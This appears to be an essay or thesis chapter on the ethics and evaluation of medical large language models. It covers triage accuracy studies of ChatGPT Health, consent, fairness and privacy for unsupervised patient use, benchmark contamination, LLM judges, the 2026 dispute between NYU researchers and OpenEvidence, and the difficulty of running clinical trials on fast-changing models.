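Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave the new service 60 written cases in 16 variations each. In clear emergencies, the service recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department in 33 of 64 responses (52%). Those 64 responses cover only a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, so 52% isn't a general rate of missed emergencies. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In 128 further responses about four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the service never recommended care that wasn't urgent enough. It seems to have trouble with emergencies that a doctor recognises from how the illness is progressing.

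In the same study, a banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses to a case in which a patient described suicidal thoughts. When normal laboratory results were added to the case, the banner appeared in none of the responses, although the danger was the same.

Later models still have this problem. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 with two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes recommended too little care and made major safety errors.

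Evidence from real patients is more encouraging. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) took place in a primary care clinic. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors followed all the conversations and never needed to end one for any of the safety reasons agreed beforehand, but they stepped in to correct or supplement up to six of them. Google's parent company funded the study, which had no control group. The result supports supervised use, but people at home use these models unsupervised. None of these newer studies compares how ordinary people do with a current model and with a search engine, so they don't show whether Bean and colleagues' main finding still holds.

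### Consent and fairness without a clinician

McDougall's worry becomes less serious in one respect, because a patient can tell a chatbot that comfort matters more than a longer life and ask it to rank the treatments again. But the chatbot's advice still depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. In cases where doctors considered both an appointment within two days and the emergency department reasonable, ChatGPT Health recommended the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. Whether that is right depends on how you weigh a wasted night in hospital against a small chance of disaster. This is the sort of value judgement McDougall had in mind, and the patient is unlikely to notice that the advice depends on it.

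Consent also changes when patients consult the model themselves. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports that 72% of US adults think it extremely or very important that providers tell them when they use AI. Patients who open a chatbot already know they are using AI, but no clinician checks their understanding, a task that Grote and Keeling say only clinicians can perform. Self-assessment is a poor substitute. In the KFF poll, 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true AI health information from false, but Bean and colleagues' participants could hardly pick the right conditions from a short list.

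Grote and Keeling's principle is still useful here, because it implies that evaluators should compare what patients in different groups end up doing. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice to 80% of people in each of two groups. The first group follows right advice 90% of the time and the second 60%, perhaps because people in the second group find it harder to understand. Right advice then leads to right action for 72% of the first group and 48% of the second, even though a test of the chatbot alone would find no bias.

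It is also uncertain whether the chatbots themselves are fair. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race, though the chatbots recommended too little care for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. Their data are compatible with a gap of anywhere from 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them, and so can't rule out a serious bias. In the same study, adding laboratory results and other measurements raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, though not in emergencies. People with access to tests may therefore get better advice than people who turn to a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor.

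Language is another source of inequality. Armitage (2024), in *Implications of Large Language Models for Clinical Practice*, points out that the training data come largely from well-funded institutions in rich, English-speaking countries, so the answers may reflect those countries' understanding of disease. Grote and Berens raise the same problem on a smaller scale when they discuss imported definitions. One response is to build models for particular regions, such as HyperCLOVA, which its developers trained on Korean text. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* describes it as better suited to local use but at risk of misrepresenting other populations. Even in Bean and colleagues' British study, which admitted only English speakers, one conversation included Australia's emergency number.

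### Health details in a company's hands

Chatbot users hand over their medical information themselves. In a February and March 2026 poll, KFF found that 41% of people who used AI for health information, or 13% of the public, had uploaded personal material such as test results or doctors' notes. Most of those who had uploaded material (65%) said they were concerned about its privacy, so concern evidently didn't stop them. An explanation of a worrying test result is useful immediately, while the harm from a leak is uncertain and probably far off.

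Ranisch notes that a chatbot, unlike a doctor, has no duty of confidentiality. The law only partly makes up for this. The systematic review contrasts the American health privacy law, HIPAA, which relies mainly on institutions to protect data, with the European Union's GDPR, which gives individuals rights such as having their data erased. According to Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, the United States has no comprehensive rules for health data that people share with AI tools.

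Much of the responsibility for privacy then falls to the user. Most AI tools have a setting that keeps a person's data out of future training, according to an expert quoted in The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), but the user has to find it. The same article reports that in summer 2025 people came across private ChatGPT conversations indexed on a public website.

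Grote and Keeling had described a related dilemma for minorities. If developers collect little data about a small group, their model will make more mistakes about its members, but collecting extra data puts those members' privacy at greater risk. With chatbots, individual users could face this dilemma when they decide whether to opt out of training. Opting out protects the user, but if many members of a small group do so, later models may serve that group worse.

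### Do language models need a new ethics?

Ong and colleagues argued in 2024 that LLMs differ substantially from other AI in their architecture and apparent emergent abilities, and that medicine needs a comprehensive framework for them. Their most persuasive point is about the open-endedness of LLMs, which they call plasticity and which Moor and colleagues had already listed among the main challenges of generalist models. They also raise the problem of intellectual property, which is not among the six areas in Grote and Berens's abstract.

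A defender of the continuity claim can accept all the technical differences, because the claim is about kinds of ethical problem. Plasticity makes patients harder to protect, but the possible harm, that someone trusts bad advice, is not new. The defender can also reply that intellectual property mainly concerns authors and publishers, and that the claim covers only the main problems. That last reply is a little too convenient, since one can call almost any new problem minor.

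Armitage needs no new framework because he applies the four established principles of medical ethics, which are that doctors should benefit patients, avoid harming them, respect their choices and treat them justly. This approach has the advantage of giving definite answers. Doctors must tell patients if an LLM may influence their care and must offer care without one to those who refuse. If the risks become small enough, doctors might even have a duty to use LLMs. This supports continuity well, because the principles were never specific to any technology.

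However, Armitage expressly sets aside patients who use LLMs on their own. He states the principles as duties of doctors, and a person using a chatbot at home has no doctor to hold to them. One could extend the duty to avoid harm to the company that runs the chatbot, but it is less clear that the company owes its users everything a doctor owes a patient. The Hastings Center's *AI in Healthcare* raises, but does not answer, the question of whether the vendor or the patient is accountable if a chatbot's reassurance leads someone to delay urgent care.

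Yang and Xu (2026), in *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care*, argue that the main risks arise in routine use, which they discuss as adoption-phase ethics. Even a highly accurate system can cause problems, they argue, if people can't tell whether a clinician stands behind its output, or if only the well-educated can interpret it. Bean and colleagues' results fit this argument, since models that named a relevant condition 95% of the time did not help the people who used them. Checking a model before release would miss that kind of failure, so Yang and Xu want continuous monitoring and ways for patients to complain, get errors corrected and reach a human.

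The continuity claim is easy to defend when it comes to the kinds of problem involved. Yang and Xu's three headings are trust, responsibility and equity, which the older debate already covered, and Grote and Berens were writing in 2020 about hospitals' reliance on algorithms. Yang and Xu mostly add advice about when and where to look. Their remedies rely heavily on clinical teams and institutional committees to run them. For someone using a chatbot at home, the company or a regulator would have to provide the complaints procedure and the human reviewer.

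## Why are medical language models hard to evaluate?

Researchers usually test a single-purpose model, such as the retinal classifier, by comparing it with doctors on the same labelled images. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, argue that this comparison proves too little, but the numbers at least have a clear meaning.

### Testing a classifier

Suppose the classifier only has to separate patients who have diabetic eye disease from patients who don't. It can flag an ill patient (a true positive, TP) or miss one (a false negative, FN). It can clear a healthy patient (a true negative, TN) or flag one by mistake (a false positive, FP). Two ratios summarise the results:

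sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it does not flag. In a hypothetical test with 100 ill and 900 healthy patients, the model flags 90 of the ill and 90 of the healthy, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Half of the patients it flags are ill. In a clinic where only 2% of patients have the disease, the same model would flag 18 ill and 98 healthy people in every 1,000, so only about 16% of those flagged would be ill.

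This is one reason to test a model at other hospitals. Another is that sensitivity and specificity can themselves fall when the cameras or the patients are different. Genin and Grote mention a system for childhood cataracts that did very well on stored data but was less accurate than senior consultants in a later trial in eye clinics. The last step is therefore a clinical trial, in which doctors treat some patients with the model's help and some without.

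### The same steps with a language model

An LLM has no defined task to be tested on. Sun, Gibbons and colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that a model's average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, can't predict how it will do on other tasks, including ones a user has just thought up. The average also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes the model makes. For example, GPT-4 passed Japan's medical licensing exam, but LLMs taking that exam sometimes chose options that a doctor must never choose.

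Sun and colleagues would rather measure underlying abilities, as psychologists do with people. They cite an analysis in which three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for 82% of the variation in LLMs' performance on 27 tasks. If that holds in medicine, a reasoning score should help predict performance on untested tasks. But it would predict only average performance, and a hospital also has to worry about rare disastrous answers.

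Other researchers try to restore the list of tasks. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) sorts medical uses into five categories that clinicians have checked, such as decision support and writing notes. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (2025) proposes specifying in advance which kinds of robustness matter for a given task. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), Ye, Dineen and colleagues distinguish four levels of use, from explaining what an MRI scan is to drafting orders for a doctor to sign, and want evidence suited to each level. These proposals are sensible, but they only work if staff keep to the listed tasks, and staff can type anything into a chat window.

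Free-text answers are also hard to evaluate because there is no agreed label to score them against. Some features are easy to check, such as whether the cited references exist. OpenEvidence is an LLM product for doctors that cites medical literature. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 references it gave in reply to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. But they did not assess whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims, which would take readers who know the field.

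Even experts disagree about which answers are better. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 American physicians compare pairs of answers on a five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better". When two physicians rated the same pair, their ratings were within one point of each other 74% to 77% of the time. Random ratings would be that close 52% of the time.

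Using another LLM as the judge is cheaper, but Feng and colleagues found that LLMs rank systems differently from physicians. They had three LLMs rate the same pairs. The LLMs generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 tended to prefer its own answers, and its rankings correlated negatively with the physicians' (−0.20, where 1 is the same order and −1 the reverse). The correlation was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. Pooling several LLM judges didn't help; the correlation was −0.07.

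The format of the test also matters. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 52% of responses to clear emergencies. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes a member of OpenAI's health team, who objected that the model had to pick a multiple-choice answer after a single message. When OpenAI reran the test and let the model respond naturally, the model asked for more information in over 80% of the worrying cases. OpenAI was testing its own product, and a model that asks for more information may still give the wrong advice. But a group at Macquarie University independently argued that the 52% figure depended heavily on the format.

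Finally, the test questions may have been in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. Developers can prevent this when they train a classifier, but an LLM's training text may include published benchmarks with their answers. A model that can work out 80 of 100 answers and has memorised half of the rest will score 90, and outsiders who can't inspect the training data have no good way to correct for the extra ten points.

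### The same case in different words

People can describe the same case to an LLM in many ways, whereas an image classifier receives a retinal photograph in one form. Ye and colleagues cite a series of studies in which small changes that kept the meaning, such as different formatting or reordered answer options, changed models' answers.

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 100 cases and asks about each in five wordings. The model answers 430 of the 500 questions correctly (86%), but it answers all five wordings correctly for only 70 cases.

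The hospital can use the 86% to estimate how many wrong answers to expect, provided that its staff phrase their questions much as the testers did. The 70% is more useful for deciding whether the hospital can rely on the model for everyone. The model gets 70 cases right however they are worded, so it can't score below 70% on any single wording, but it could score exactly 70% on one. For example, it might score 90% on four wordings and 70% on the fifth, which would still average 86%, and the fifth might be how people write when English is their second language.

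Neither number shows which cases are dangerous. The 70 wrong answers are spread over 30 cases, and as many as ten of those cases could be wrong in every wording. Asking again in different words would not reveal the mistake in those ten. In the other 20, the answers would conflict, and a careful doctor might notice. So the hospital should ask for the results case by case, with a note of how much harm each wrong answer could do.

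For an image classifier, reliability mostly means that its error rate stays about the same on new images. An LLM also has to give consistent answers across wordings, users and tasks, and it may be reliable in one of these respects but not another. In a December 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Grote and colleagues called for rethinking reliability itself, beyond adding more tests of the old kind.

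### General models against medical products

A dispute in the summer of 2026 involved nearly all of these problems. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) had compared general LLMs with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another product for clinicians. *Nature Medicine* published an expanded version with newer general models on 12 June 2026.

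The researchers, based at NYU Langone Health in New York, used three tests. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and they took 500. They took another 500 tasks from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores written answers against criteria set by physicians. The third test used 100 questions that NYU clinicians had put to the hospital's own version of GPT during their work. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them, with three ratings per answer. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, a news report for the German publisher heise, gives the results:

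| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Clinicians' real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google's AI search summary | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The general models scored higher on all three tests, although Claude led OpenEvidence on MedQA by just three questions out of 500. The physicians found no significant differences in safety. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the clinicians' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. Declining makes a response less complete, but a doctor may prefer it to a guess.

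Some of the strongest objections came from an anonymous reviewer before publication. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the first version used only MedQA and HealthBench, and an OpenAI model was the sole grader on HealthBench. The reviewer called this circular, since OpenAI had made the benchmark, the grader and one of the leading models being tested. The reviewer also objected that both benchmarks were public, and that the researchers had typed questions into the clinical products by hand but reached the general models through a programming interface (API). In response, Vishwanath and colleagues added the clinicians' questions and replaced the single grader with a panel of three LLMs from different companies. The reviewer still thought the physicians' ratings should be the primary evidence.

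OpenEvidence called for a retraction. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the company alleged contamination and an undisclosed conflict of interest, because NYU had asked for access to OpenEvidence to power its own medical AI and been refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team had disclosed its interests as the rules required. The contamination objection is a good one against MedQA and HealthBench, but it doesn't affect the clinicians' questions, which had never been public. It is also a slightly awkward objection for OpenEvidence to raise, since, as Kucharski points out, the company had advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam a year earlier.

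UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce the test because the researchers had released only some of the questions. It is hard to see how the researchers could have satisfied both companies. If they publish all the questions, other teams can repeat the test, but the next models may train on them. Keeping the questions private avoids that problem but requires everyone to trust the reported results.

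Feng and colleagues then got the opposite result. Their physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. The main measure was the win difference, (wins − losses) / comparisons. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7%, Gemini and Claude each scored about −2%, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1%.

Each study drew its questions from the users of one kind of system, and that kind did better. This explains at most part of the difference in results, because OpenEvidence also came out ahead when Feng and colleagues used HealthBench questions, with an accuracy win difference of +14.1%. The grading probably matters as well. NYU's HealthBench graders were LLMs applying fixed criteria, while Feng's were physicians choosing between two answers. The physicians also tended to favor longer answers. Every system had a positive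 win difference for accuracy when its own answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

*Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) describes how a third group, the research network ARISE, tested for harm with NOHARM, a benchmark it built from real requests for specialist advice. Four clinical products, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general LLMs. The most common severe error was leaving out something critical.

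These results don't support a ranking, but they do show how much general models have improved. Models not built specifically for medicine now answer over 90% of licensing-style questions correctly, and all 12 NYU physicians rated them above two products designed for doctors. Even in the study that favoured OpenEvidence, Gemini and Claude came out about even on accuracy.

### Repeating a study of a company's model

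The 2026 dispute illustrates well Grote and Berens's warning that corporate interests threaten reproducibility and replicability. The NYU preprint of December 2025 tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the team had replaced all three with newer models by the time the article appeared in June. That month, Feng and colleagues were already testing later versions of GPT and Claude. OpenEvidence has no version numbers, so they could record only that they had used the version running on 15 June. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review that found just 11 studies of the product, notes that the product's continuous updates make those studies hard to compare.

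If two studies of such a product disagree, outsiders can't tell whether one of them is wrong or the company changed the product in between. This harms replicability as well as reproducibility, because a new study may be testing a different system.

Companies also influence who does the testing. Clinical AI companies typically don't offer researchers an API, so Oermann's team had to enter every question by hand. Daniel Nadler, the head of OpenEvidence, told Palmer that the company would give access case by case, and only if it could be very vocal about how to do the research properly. UpToDate's product does not appear in the NOHARM results. Its owner, Wolters Kluwer (2026), instead describes its own validation framework, combining automated tests with review by physician editors.

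Feng's study was also partly a company project. OpenEvidence approached the researchers three days after the NYU article came out, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians who took part. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. However, none of the researchers works for OpenEvidence, and they planned the analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. They also published the questions, answers and ratings so that others can check the calculations, although nobody outside OpenEvidence can test its June version on new questions.

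One reply is that researchers should use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and keep. This solves the problem of disappearing versions, and some of these models perform well. On *PsychiatryBench*, a set of psychiatric tasks, Google's open medical model MedGemma averaged 78.5% and the open general model DeepSeek-R1 80.4%, against 80.2% for the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small open models are also cheap to test. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that the most expensive model in its comparison had 500 times the computing cost of the smallest MedGemma.

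But open weights don't have to come with open training data, so contamination remains possible. MedGemma also did much worse on open-ended work, scoring 81.7% on management plans compared with 96.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. And studying an open model gives a hospital little information about the closed product its doctors already use. Companies could keep numbered versions of closed products available for some years and let independent researchers test them without conditions. That would solve most of the reproducibility problem, but it would keep models in use as their medical knowledge became outdated. The companies would also have to agree. ARISE got API access from four of them after it published its method and sample cases, so openness from researchers sometimes helps.

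### From a test score to a healthier patient

Even a clean, repeatable test would not show that patients benefit. Suppose one system answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 90. The doctor might have known three of the five extra answers anyway and might disregard another. Only one patient would then get different treatment, and it may not work better. In an ARISE trial, doctors often ignored good advice from GPT-5.4.

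Genin and Grote made a related point about classifiers, which researchers tend to evaluate by a surrogate, such as diagnostic accuracy, instead of by patients' health. For example, an AI system for colonoscopy found more small polyps, but it is debatable whether removing those prevents cancer, and finding them can lead to harmful treatment. A language model's benchmark score is an even less direct measure of patients' health than diagnostic accuracy.

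Genin and Grote accept that randomised trials are necessary, but argue that randomising patients isn't enough. Several of the early AI trials involved only four to eight clinicians. If researchers assign three senior and three junior doctors to two groups by tossing a coin for each, there is a one in four chance that all the seniors end up in the same group, and the trial may then measure the effect of experience instead of the effect of AI. Genin and Grote suggest randomising each pairing of doctor and patient, so that every doctor works both with and without the system. With an LLM, however, a doctor may learn something from the model and then use it on a patient who was supposed to get care without AI.

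Doctors may also try harder because they know they are competing with a machine. Genin and Grote call this a John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who worked himself to death trying to beat a steam drill. The colonoscopy researchers tried to prevent it with a sham system that flagged bubbles and faeces, so that doctors in both groups received alerts. Genin and Grote object that this compared AI assistance with sabotage and put patients at risk. They prefer having a human colleague in another room produce the alerts. A sham LLM would be worse than the sham colonoscopy system, since it would have to give doctors plausible bad advice, and a colleague could hardly write like an LLM at the same speed.

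To address novelty effects, they recommend running trials for longer than a few weeks, until doctors have got used to the system. That is good advice for a classifier that stays the same, but it conflicts with LLM companies' release schedules. Jonathan Chen of Stanford, one of the NOHARM researchers, told Palmer that "the technology moves faster than RCTs can finish". Genin and Grote had left systems that keep changing after training as an open problem, warning that a system could pass a fairness test and later develop a new bias.

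Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. The large Kenyan trial followed patients but found no clear difference in treatment failure. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, thinks nobody expects reference material to affect outcomes by itself. His point is fair for looking up a drug dose, but less so for a product whose maker advertises it for high-stakes decisions.

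Nadler and Oermann agree on little else, but both suggest following large numbers of patients without a conventional trial. Nadler would compare readmissions, medical errors and deaths between health systems that happened to adopt different tools. Ethan Goh of ARISE warns that such a study would have many confounding factors. Hospitals that buy a tool early, for example, may well be richer or better staffed. But the study could continue as the models change, so it would measure the effect of a product together with its updates, which is arguably what a hospital is buying.
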